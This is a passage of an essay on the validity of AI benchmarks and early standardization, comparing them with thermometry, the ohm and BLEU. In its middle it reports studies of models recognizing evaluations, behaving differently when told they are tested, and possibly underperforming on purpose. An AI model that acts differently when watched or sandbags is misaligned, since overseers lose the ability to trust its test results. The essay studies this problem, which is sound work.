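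Scores on two tests can correlate strongly even if the tests measure different abilities, because newer models are better at almost everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the single factor that best summarized the scores. Similarly, vocabulary correlates with shoe size among children of mixed ages because both increase with age. A high correlation between GPQA and another reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that either one measures reasoning.

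Testers therefore also need to show that their test's scores differ from measures of other things. On GPQA, for example, a model might simply know the answer instead of reasoning its way to it. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other. When they tried to predict individual answers, giving each model a single ability worked nearly as well as giving it one ability for reasoning and another for knowledge. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark therefore gives little reason to say "reasoning" instead of "knowledge". The two could still be distinct, because developers may have improved both together, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability.

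Benchmarks can measure separate traits when their designers aim for that. Some benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and researchers built others to catch models that refuse harmless requests. In the same study, models that did well on the first kind tended to do worse on the second, and predicting their answers clearly required two separate traits.

The study also found that BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies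 publish with a new model, so it is close to a de facto standard. This is a strong example for critics of early standardization, although Desai and colleagues could only find the problem because they had comparable results from many other tests.

The last kind of evidence is whether scores predict real outcomes. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparing GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams, and tracking how well the same systems later perform across scientific fields. Such evidence is scarce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, reports that relatively little is known about how benchmark scores relate to practical usefulness.

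Two studies of beginners in biology show how much the choice of outcome can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, access to AI did not improve the main outcome, which was completing a sequence of tasks. Too few people in either group finished for a firm conclusion, and AI did help participants grow cells and get further through the procedures. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Helping a beginner also differs from reasoning at graduate level. Still, anyone predicting the laboratory results from the computer-based ones would have expected a bigger effect.

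### Two frameworks for justifying a test

How much of this evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues build their framework around that idea. They first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a certain kind of question, or about an abstract construct. Then they ask how far that is from what the test recorded. The further away it is, the more evidence the claim needs:

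| Claim based on a GPQA score | What the person making the claim has to show |
|---|---|
| The model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | The questions cover those sciences fairly, and the result holds for new questions of the same kind |
| The model would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | All of the above, and that GPQA scores predict exam results |
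| The model reasons at graduate level in science | All of the above, and that GPQA scores agree with other tests of scientific reasoning and don't just reflect knowledge or memory |

On this view, a test can be valid only for a particular claim. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." GPQA could be a good standard test for the claim in the first row and a poor one for the claim in the last. A standards body could therefore publish a list of permitted claims along with a test, but people quote scores without the list. Salaudeen and colleagues treat the consequences of using a test as a separate part of its validity, and they worry that high GPQA scores could lead employers to replace people with unsuitable technology.

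Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), a group led from Microsoft Research, propose a four-level framework in *Position*. They borrow it from political science, where researchers have long tried to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. For scientific reasoning, the first level is everything that people mean by the term. The second is an explicit definition, such as "drawing a conclusion that the data support and no textbook states". The third is the instrument, meaning the questions and the rules for marking them, and the fourth is the scores. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. MATH and FrontierMath both count as measures of mathematical reasoning, but MATH's makers wrote of "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's makers had contributions to research in mind. With a written definition, a mathematician who can't read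 a test's code could still object to what the test sets out to measure.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) extends the framework beyond the concept. Testers must also define the amount they are measuring, the cases they are looking at, and the population those cases represent. A company that wants to know how often its search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use will greatly overestimate the rate if it tests with prompts its staff wrote to provoke stereotypes. Requiring testers to state the population would make that mistake easy to see.

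The "shared standard" standardizes how people justify a test, not the test itself. Two laboratories could both follow it, define scientific reasoning differently, and publish scores that nobody should compare, though a reader could see exactly where their definitions differed. Chouldechova and colleagues say they offer no guidance on how to carry out the measurement. So the framework does little for comparability, but like a reporting rule it is fairly safe to adopt early, because no scores depend on it. The bigger danger is that it achieves nothing, because a laboratory can always write a plausible justification for a test it has already chosen. Both papers rely on worked examples, and it is still unclear whether teams that use the framework build better tests.

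### How much evidence test-makers provide

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how benchmark designers justify their tests. The review began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut those to 522. Then 29 experts checked the remaining papers by hand and reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

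Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were of contested concepts, which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4 percent) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 percent compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

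Anyone who tests reasoning or harmlessness has to choose a contested concept, so that choice isn't a fault in itself. The low use of statistics is harder to excuse, because calculating a margin of error takes little work and doesn't require agreement about concepts. The figure of 53.4 percent may be too high, because it includes papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

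Many designers also used whatever material was easy to get. Such material was the only source of test items in 12.3 percent of the papers and one of several sources in another 27.0 percent. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them won't show how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

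The review assigned one main reviewer to each paper, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference. Even so, a standards body that picked one of these benchmarks at random would have had nearly an even chance of choosing one whose makers offered no evidence that it measured what it claimed to measure.

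### Why the evidence expires

An AI test can lose its validity even if its questions stay the same, because models change in response to the test. Validity evidence for a ruler lasts because the things people measure with it don't change in this way.

One cause is that scores reach the ceiling. A test of 198 questions can no longer distinguish models that score 93 and 96 percent, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points and two equally good models would differ by at least 3 points about one time in five. It also becomes harder to check what the test measures, because checks based on correlation need scores that differ. Errors in the test matter more too, since faulty questions may account for most of the marks a model still loses. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search of nine popular benchmarks that found wrong answer keys,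 ambiguous questions and graders that would accept "4" but reject "4.00". The search found additional bad questions even in two benchmarks that another team had already cleaned.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rates 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the gap's standard error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high.

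The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which they made to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If five leading models score between 89 and 91 percent on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.80. With the usual standard error, it would be almost zero, because a gap of 2 points on that many questions is nearly five standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. The finding that private test sets don't prevent saturation is also weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

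Top scores can be good news because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, they mean that models have mastered the task if the test is valid. Near-perfect scores on GPQA would come close to settling the first claim in the table, about multiple-choice questions, provided that models hadn't seen the questions before. They would do little to settle the claim about graduate-level reasoning.

Models have often seen the test questions, or very similar ones, before. The questions get into training data when developers copy large parts of the web, and Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. A correct answer may then show memory instead of reasoning, so the same score supports a weaker claim than it did when the test was new. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Bean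 and colleagues also describe a slower process, requiring no leak, in which everyone tries to improve on one benchmark and the techniques that survive are those that suit it. Software can detect some leaked questions, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that each method misses some kinds of leak and that none can certify that a test will stay clean.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and records of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50 percent. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family was the best at this. Evidence that a test worked on older models may therefore not apply to newer ones.

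Recognition damages a test only if it changes what the model does, and the results on that are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and others in which they behaved more safely. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias that the researchers were measuring. The problem is probably worse for tests of behaviour than for GPQA, where knowing that it is taking an exam doesn't help a model work out the chemistry, though it could still underperform on purpose. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

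### What "settled" could mean

If "settled" means proof that a test measures what it claims to measure, no test will ever qualify, and a rule against common methods until validity is settled would ban them permanently. In their 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo explain that very different theories about what produces a model's answers can predict the same pattern of answers. If models that know more also reason better, for example, GPQA results could look the same whether the questions draw on knowledge, reasoning or both. Researchers can only build up evidence that makes one explanation more believable than the others. Salaudeen and colleagues note that people have been testing human intelligence for over a century and are still trying to make those tests more valid.

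A standards body might instead require a test to pass some agreed statistical check, but reasonable checks can disagree. Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything beyond general ability. In one check, Zhu looked for a separate factor behind those four benchmarks and found none. In another, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the others. Describing each model by three factors gave better predictions than a single general score with some statistical methods, but worse ones with others. The two checks partly answer different questions, though Zhu presents them as opposite verdicts on the same benchmarks. Three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better, so the second check doesn't show that the professional ones are special. Still, if a rule required only that a test pass a validity check, the test's makers could choose one that it passes.

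It makes more sense to call a test settled for a particular claim, a particular use and a limited time. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how valid is valid enough, but the bar should be higher when more is at stake. For the claim about graduate-level reasoning, a reasonable bar might be that independent teams had tried and failed to explain the scores by knowledge or memory, and that the scores had correctly predicted some result outside the test for models released later. The evidence would need checking again whenever scores neared the maximum or the questions leaked. Someone choosing a model to help with homework could accept much weaker evidence. Any such bar is a judgment, and official bodies have no set method for it either. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's AI centre, lists how to develop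 construct validity as an open question.

### Does validity have to come first?

Supporters of early standards argue that waiting until tests are validated is circular, because validity studies need comparable results. Physicists faced the same problem with temperature, which they had to study before they had a thermometer they could trust.

The argument that differences in test set-up hide real agreement between tests is mathematically sound. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of the variation in each test's scores that come from real differences between models. Suppose two tests of scientific reasoning have a true correlation of 0.9, but 40 percent of the variation in each comes from laboratories' different set-ups. The observed correlation will be 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the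 tests measure different things.

Desai and colleagues compared their results with those in the public HELM collection, using the same models and benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where the form of the answer mattered more. They left those four out of their analysis. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both collections.

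But this doesn't show that the field needs early standards. A validity study requires consistent testing within the study, which one team can provide without a field-wide agreement. Desai and colleagues tested all 53 models themselves, using about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips. Zhu used scores from one company that tests every model the same way. Desai and colleagues do call for a standardized public collection of item-level results, but that would standardize reporting and data formats, not test items or pass marks.

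Too much uniformity would make it harder to check whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they used the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, than if they were meant to measure the same thing. If every test of scientific reasoning were multiple choice, nobody could tell from their agreement whether they measured reasoning or skill at multiple choice. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed addressing this problem by measuring each construct with several methods and using each method for several constructs. A standard that allowed only one test per construct would rule this out.

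The supporters' case is stronger for expensive tests. To keep costs down, Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Long agent tasks and laboratory trials with human participants cost far more, and a single team can rarely run enough of them to study what they measure. Several institutes would have to pool their results, which requires agreeing on a procedure beforehand. They could still learn what the test measures, as long as some of them also ran a second test of the same ability, built differently.

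## What thermometers and the ohm show about fixing a measure early

People used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists had a theory of temperature. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites this history to argue that researchers should keep refining AI metrics as they use them. In the 1860s, telegraph engineers urgently needed a unit of electrical resistance, and the first version of the ohm was almost 1 percent off. Both measures eventually turned out well. Whether they support early standards for AI tests depends on how scientists found the errors, and on whether AI researchers could find errors in their tests the same way.

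### Checking a thermometer without a better one

A liquid thermometer shows the height of a column, which its maker has to convert into degrees. Makers usually marked the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. These temperatures are right only if the liquid expands evenly. Checking that would require comparing the liquid's volume with the true temperature at many points, which takes a thermometer already known to be right.

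The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists dealt with this circle. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give the problem in general form. To measure a hidden quantity X through a visible quantity Y, a scientist needs the law X = f(Y), but nobody can test that law without already knowing values of X. This was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 25 °C, an alcohol thermometer reads 22 and a water thermometer reads 5, although all three match at 0 and 100.

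In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published an attempt to break the circle by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should have. On his scale, where water boiled at 80 degrees, equal parts of freezing and boiling water should have come to 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and his theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. To settle the disagreement, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

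Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds the same circle in measures of quality of life as in thermometry. It also applies to a test like GPQA, because checking whether its scores rise in step with reasoning ability would require another measure of reasoning ability.

### What Regnault's comparison could rule out

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree under the same conditions. He called this property comparability. The nearest equivalent for AI tests is reproducibility.

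Mercury thermometers did badly. Regnault made them with several kinds of glass, which also expands when heated, and compared them with an air thermometer. These are some of the readings that Chang reports, in °C:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
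| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault then compared two air thermometers that he had filled to different densities. Between 0 and 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 °C.

He could reject mercury without knowing a single true temperature. At the hottest point in the table, the two mercury thermometers can't both be right, and the user can't work out from the properties of mercury which glass to trust. He only had to assume that a thing has just one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and holds that neither logic nor experience can prove it, although it is hard to imagine doing without it.

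But Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains that Regnault had shown only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, which could not prove they were accurate. Thermometers that were all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly. More realistically, if air expanded unevenly in the same way at every density, all air thermometers would have the same error. Regnault also tried a thermometer filled with a gaseous sulphur compound, and it differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320 °C. Chang points out that two types of thermometer could each have passed the test while disagreeing with each other, or that every type could have failed. Regnault was lucky to get a clear winner. He also had to decide when to stop testing, because there is always something else to vary.

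AI testers can use the same method. Suppose the institute that built the repair test draws two separate sets of 50 programs from the same pool. If a model's scores on them differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the way the institute draws or grades the programs. But with sets this small, chance alone can produce a large difference. For a model that can repair 40 percent of the pool, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about 19 points, compared with about 3 points if each set had 2,000 programs. Regnault could reject mercury over a gap of a few degrees because his readings were precise to a fraction of a degree. A small benchmark's scores are so imprecise that it could pass this kind of comparison while being quite inconsistent.

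The other half of the lesson, that agreement doesn't prove correctness, also has an AI example. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes an item from AusClinBench, a test of how well AI systems know current Australian clinical policy. Eight systems agreed on an answer, as did an AI auditor checking the answer key, but the primary source showed that the answer was wrong. This is only one item, but the result isn't surprising, because systems that learned from much the same text can share a mistake, just as thermometers filled with the same liquid can.

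### Correcting a scale while using it

Chang calls the way thermometry advanced "epistemic iteration." In the HPS Podcast's summary, researchers begin from an imperfect position and then use what they learn to correct it. Regnault's air thermometer is a small example. It had thin connecting tubes, and he measured the temperature of the air in them with a mercury thermometer, the type he was discrediting. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held little air, mercury worked well enough at the temperatures involved, and the finished instruments agreed with each other anyway.

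The missing proof came from the theoretical work of William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had worked alongside Regnault in 1845. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) describes how Thomson went on to define temperature by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, so that the definition didn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records that experiments by Thomson and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new definition, which Regnault's comparisons alone could not have established.

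Laboratories can now measure temperature by what BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2019) calls a primary method, one that scientists understand completely and that needs no reference standard of the same quantity. For example, they can calculate the temperature of argon from the speed of sound in it. Scientists used poor thermometers to build a theory that then let them check thermometers without relying on earlier ones.

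Primary methods are slow. Machin says the sound-based instrument can take a week to measure one temperature. Since 1927, most laboratories have therefore relied on an international scale, which assigns temperatures to fixed points, such as the freezing points of certain metals, and specifies the practical instruments and formulas to use in between. Quinn (2004), a former director of the bureau that oversees the scale, describes its revisions in *Temperature Scales from the early days of thermometry to the 21st century*.

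| Scale | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | First international scale for a wide range of temperatures, adopted as provisional | The leading national laboratories each had their own |
| 1948 | Removed the coldest part of the range, and moved the point where one instrument takes over from another | The cold readings were unreliable, and there was a gap near 660 °C |
| 1968 | Extended the scale down to about −259 °C and redefined its unit | Low-temperature physics was growing, and the old unit didn't quite match the theoretical one |
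| 1990 | Extended the scale to within 1 degree of absolute zero, dropped one type of instrument and corrected many values | The 1968 scale differed from true temperature even near room temperature |

The gap near 660 °C shows how a standard can expose its own faults. The 1927 scale used a platinum thermometer up to 660 °C and a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the voltage between two metals, above that. Makers of aluminium then improved their product, which slightly changed its freezing point. The thermocouple now put that point just below 660 °C and the platinum thermometer put it just above, so neither instrument could officially measure it, because each reading fell outside the range the scale allowed for that instrument. The committee could see the problem because the scale switched instruments at that temperature and their readings disagreed.

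Some errors were harder to remove. The definition of the kelvin put absolute zero 273.15 degrees below the freezing point of water. Later work showed that the figure should have been 273.22 for there to be exactly 100 degrees between freezing and boiling. By then it was too late to change the definition, so the degree stayed slightly larger than intended. As a result, water at standard pressure boils at about 99.97 °C (100 × 273.15 / 273.22).

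Machin writes that every revision brought the scale closer to true thermodynamic temperature, but Quinn writes that the 1948 scale was more accurate than its 1968 replacement in some parts of the range. So even with excellent science, a revision can make a scale less accurate in places. Physicists know about this loss of accuracy only because they had independent ways to measure temperature.

### Were these early standards?

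The international scales are weak evidence for early standardization, because they weren't early. By 1927, Thomson's theory was more than 70 years old, and physicists had measured the fixed points with gas thermometers. They had good evidence that the scale measured temperature before they adopted it.

Early thermometers, by contrast, had no common scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, as quoted in NYU's notes, that each craftsman graduated thermometers by a private standard "without any agreement or reference to one another." A 1754 thermometer in Utrecht shows 18 scales side by side, and *The emergence of temperature scales* (Machin, 2026) reproduces a conversion table from about 1789 with 28. Fahrenheit's, Réaumur's and Celsius's scales gradually displaced the rest without any official body choosing among them.

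Thermometry had one real early standard. In 1665 Robert Hooke described a thermometer to the Royal Society in London, and others calibrated their own instruments against it. The society used it until 1709, and it was used for the first systematic weather records. According to Quinn, readings taken by different people at the same time agreed on average to within the equivalent of 1.5 °C and never differed by more than 4 °C. Hooke had no theory of temperature and no proof that his liquid expanded evenly, yet observers with his scale could compare the weather in different places. This is probably the best example from thermometry for supporters of early standards.

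But Hooke's standard didn't stop anyone from building a different thermometer. Fahrenheit worked with mercury and Guillaume Amontons with air, and both types were still in use when Regnault began his comparisons. If an authority had made mercury compulsory in 1750 and everyone had stopped making air thermometers, Regnault could still have discovered that mercury thermometers disagreed with each other, but he would have had nothing better to replace them with.

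### Why the first ohm was wrong and how much it mattered

By the 1850s, telegraph companies had laid long cables, some under the sea. Engineers tested them by measuring resistance, the degree to which a wire opposes an electric current. Jayson (2015), in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*, notes that each company had its own standard of resistance. IEEE's *Standardisation of the OHM* describes how some engineers used coils that they had matched to a mile of telegraph wire. These coils were convenient, but they made results hard to compare between companies that used different wire.

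Hunt (2020) writes in *Units and Standards* that without agreed standards it was almost impossible to take accurate electrical knowledge beyond a single laboratory or testing room. In 1861 the engineers Latimer Clark and Charles Bright proposed that the British Association for the Advancement of Science establish common units. Thomson also pressed for action, and the association set up a committee that included him and James Clerk Maxwell. According to Grant and Thompson, in *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867*, the committee considered several metal wires and Werner Siemens's proposed column of mercury. It settled on a unit derived from the metric system, in a size convenient for telegraph engineers.

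The ohm had a definition and a physical standard, and only the standard was wrong. The definition tied resistance to length and time, and by 1873 the committee had set the ohm at 10⁹ of the basic electromagnetic units. The standard was a set of coils meant to have exactly this resistance, but the American physicist Henry Rowland reported in *Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance* that they were off by about 0.88 percent.

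The error probably made very little difference to telegraph engineers. Suppose an engineer knows that a mile of cable has a resistance of 5 units and measures 500 units between the shore and a break. Dividing 500 by 5 puts the break 100 miles out. If the unit is 0.88 percent off, both figures are wrong by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the repair ship still goes to the right place. This assumes the break itself adds no resistance.

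Physicists had more reason to care about the error. The heat a current produces in a wire each second is the square of the current multiplied by the resistance, so anyone who used the faulty coils to calculate heat in absolute units would be off by 0.88 percent. Relations like this also help expose the error, because a physicist can measure the heat directly and find that it doesn't match the calculation.

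Electricians fixed the problem by changing the ohm. They could instead have kept the coils and applied a correction in calculations that needed one, as people had done with the metre, which was meant to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator but isn't exactly that. Either way, the old records remained usable, since anybody could convert them by multiplying by one number.

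The ohm was early in that engineers adopted it before they could make it accurately. The committee was uncertain about the size of the unit, but there was never much doubt that resistance was a real property of a coil. Georg Ohm's law relating current, voltage and resistance was already decades old, and laboratories could tell very precisely whether two coils had the same resistance. An equivalent for AI might be a standard way to count the computing power used in training that turned out to be 1 percent too low. Errors in benchmark scores, by contrast, usually differ from model to model, so no single factor can correct old results.

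### Which conditions hold for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists several reasons why AI is hard to measure, and thermometry makes some of them look less serious. One is that researchers have to infer an AI system's abilities from indirect signs. Early physicists also had to infer temperature from the height of a liquid, which is how the circle arose. Another is that AI performance depends heavily on context. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, and scientists dealt with this by specifying the pressure. That was fairly easy because pressure has such a large effect, but nobody has a complete list of the settings that matter for AI systems.

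AI systems change as developers retrain them, but a laboratory with a copy of a model can keep that version fixed and test it as often as it likes. Deciding what ought to have a single value is harder. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro, almost 10 points apart, came from different scaffolds. If the test is supposed to measure an ability of the model alone, the scores conflict, and Regnault would have rejected the method. If it measures what the model and scaffold can do together, both scores may be right. Regnault could assume that his oil bath had one temperature, but AI testers first have to decide whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model and scaffold together, and the best choice depends on the purpose of the test.

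The greatest difference is that physical laws connect temperature to many other quantities, including pressure, energy, the speed of sound and the radiation from a hot object, so an error in the temperature scale causes mismatches with measurements of those quantities. By the 1980s, measurements with gas, sound and radiation all confirmed that the 1968 scale was off. Psychologists call a web of links between a construct and other things a nomological network, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks need one too. So far, few such links are known. No known law predicts how much a model's performance as a research assistant should improve if its reasoning ability doubles, or even defines what doubling reasoning ability would mean.

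Without such laws, researchers can still look for agreement between methods that work in different ways. Such agreement helped discredit the thermometer of the 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics had other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Agreement between a cooling time and the expansion of air is good evidence because it is hard to think of a mistake that would affect both equally. AI benchmarks can agree because they share a format or because newer models are generally better, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

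AI evaluation most clearly fails the condition that the object must not react to the test. A cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea, but physicists can calculate the effect and correct for it. Publishing a standard for thermometers doesn't change the tea's temperature, whereas developers train models to do well on published tests. Truong and Koyejo argue that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, becomes a structural force as more groups rely on a benchmark. Adopting an AI test as a standard can therefore make the test less accurate. Regnault's comparison wouldn't reveal this, because a model trained on short programs with one flaw would get the same inflated score on the repair test in every laboratory.

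Some of the argument from thermometry still holds. Researchers don't need a theory of intelligence to reject a test that gives inconsistent results, and they are more likely to notice inconsistencies if several laboratories follow the same procedure. The second step, correcting the standard, requires some evidence from outside the test. *Toward an Evaluation Science* gives an example, though for a slightly different purpose. Efforts to make driving safer first focused on drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, so attention moved to seatbelts and how well cars protect people in a crash. People could see that the first approach wasn't enough because they could count accidents whatever theory they held.

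Some AI tests can be checked against similar outside evidence. An institute can compare scores on a biology test with the results of laboratory trials, or scores on the repair test with the number of repairs that hold up in real software. In those cases an imperfect common method can serve as a starting point, as long as someone collects the outside evidence and other methods remain in use. Outside evidence is much harder to get for a tendency such as honesty when nobody is watching, so a flawed standard could last for years without producing any result that looked wrong.

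### Proposals for a measurement theory of AI

Several groups want AI evaluation to become more like metrology, the science of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current ways of assessing AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision. It also says better metrology should reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, if a test is accurate only to within 20 points, a cautious regulator has to act long before a model reaches the dangerous level.

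Perrier proposes a formal theory that would combine metrology, psychological testing and the mathematics of measurement. One component, the representational theory of measurement, gives conditions under which numbers can stand for a property. The tester starts with a relation between things, such as "is at least as capable as", and asks whether numbers can reproduce it. They can only do so if the relation is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C.

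Heat meets the corresponding condition, since it never flows by itself from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. AI systems may not. Suppose three models have these scores:

| | Coding | Chemistry | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 30 | 90 |

If "more capable" means better at most of the tasks, then B is more capable than A, C is more capable than B, and A is more capable than C. No set of numbers can represent that order. Averaging gives each model 60, but ignores the relation that the tester set out to measure. A tester can avoid the problem by measuring coding, chemistry and translation separately. A theory that reveals this problem is useful, and testers can easily check for it before fixing a standard. But Perrier's paper is an outline, and a scale that met all its conditions could still measure the wrong thing.

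*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) puts more weight on agreement. It notes that the metre rests on a consensus about a unit, and cites Chang for the claim that temperature was "invented" as a construct in the same way. The comparison holds for units, since nothing in nature required 100 degrees between freezing and boiling, and a scale for AI abilities would need some equally arbitrary choices. But people could agree on the length of the metre because they already knew how to tell whether one rod was longer than another. Researchers can settle the size of a unit of reasoning by consensus only after they have shown that it measures a single quantity.

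*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes applying psychologists' statistical models to benchmark results. It notes that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark. The paper says that with only one mathematics benchmark "we would indeed be in trouble", and that the approach is possible because many exist. Progress in thermometry likewise depended on having several kinds of thermometer to compare. A standards body that followed this reasoning would publish common rules for running and reporting many tests, and would be slow to name one the official test of mathematical ability.

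### The danger of learning only from successes

Thermometers and the ohm are famous partly because they worked. According to a course outline from Western University, histories of science often focus on successful measurements. Suppose scientists had fixed 100 measures early and 10 turned out well. A historian who studied only those 10 would find that every success began with an early standard, even though the other 90 early standards had failed. Nobody has a complete list of early measures, so the real success rate is unknown. In some other fields, poor early measures have lasted for generations.

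Even the history of thermometry contains lasting mistakes. In 1657 a scientific academy in Florence tried mercury in its thermometers and concluded that alcohol was better. Quinn calls this a pity, because he thinks Florentine glassblowers were skilled enough to make precision mercury thermometers about 60 years before Fahrenheit did. The academy's judgment may have put others off mercury, even though it issued no binding standard.

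The thermocouple is a more troubling example, because it was part of the official scale. When the leading laboratories were agreeing on the scale in 1923, the American Bureau of Standards asked for a thermocouple because its staff thought the platinum thermometer should not be used above 650 °C. Britain's National Physical Laboratory resisted at first, but the scale included the thermocouple and kept it through the revisions of 1948 and 1968. The 1990 scale replaced it, partly with a platinum thermometer. Mangum (1990), in *Special Report on the International Temperature Scale of 1990*, reports that the switch to platinum improved reproducibility more than any other change in the new scale. Removing one poor instrument took more than 60 years, even though thermometry had a sound theory, independent ways to check its results and, from 1937, a permanent committee of experts.

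## Measures that were fixed early and proved hard to replace

A measure can last for decades without an official body behind it. Psychiatrists still rate depression on a scale from 1960, and machine translation researchers still score their systems with BLEU, a formula from 2002. Critics in both fields found serious faults in these measures and proposed alternatives that did better in tests. BLEU is the closer parallel to AI evaluation because it is only software and no law required anyone to use it.

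### How a provisional measure becomes permanent

Suppose the institute behind the repair test publishes it as a stopgap, to be used until somebody builds a better one. It could become permanent in five steps:

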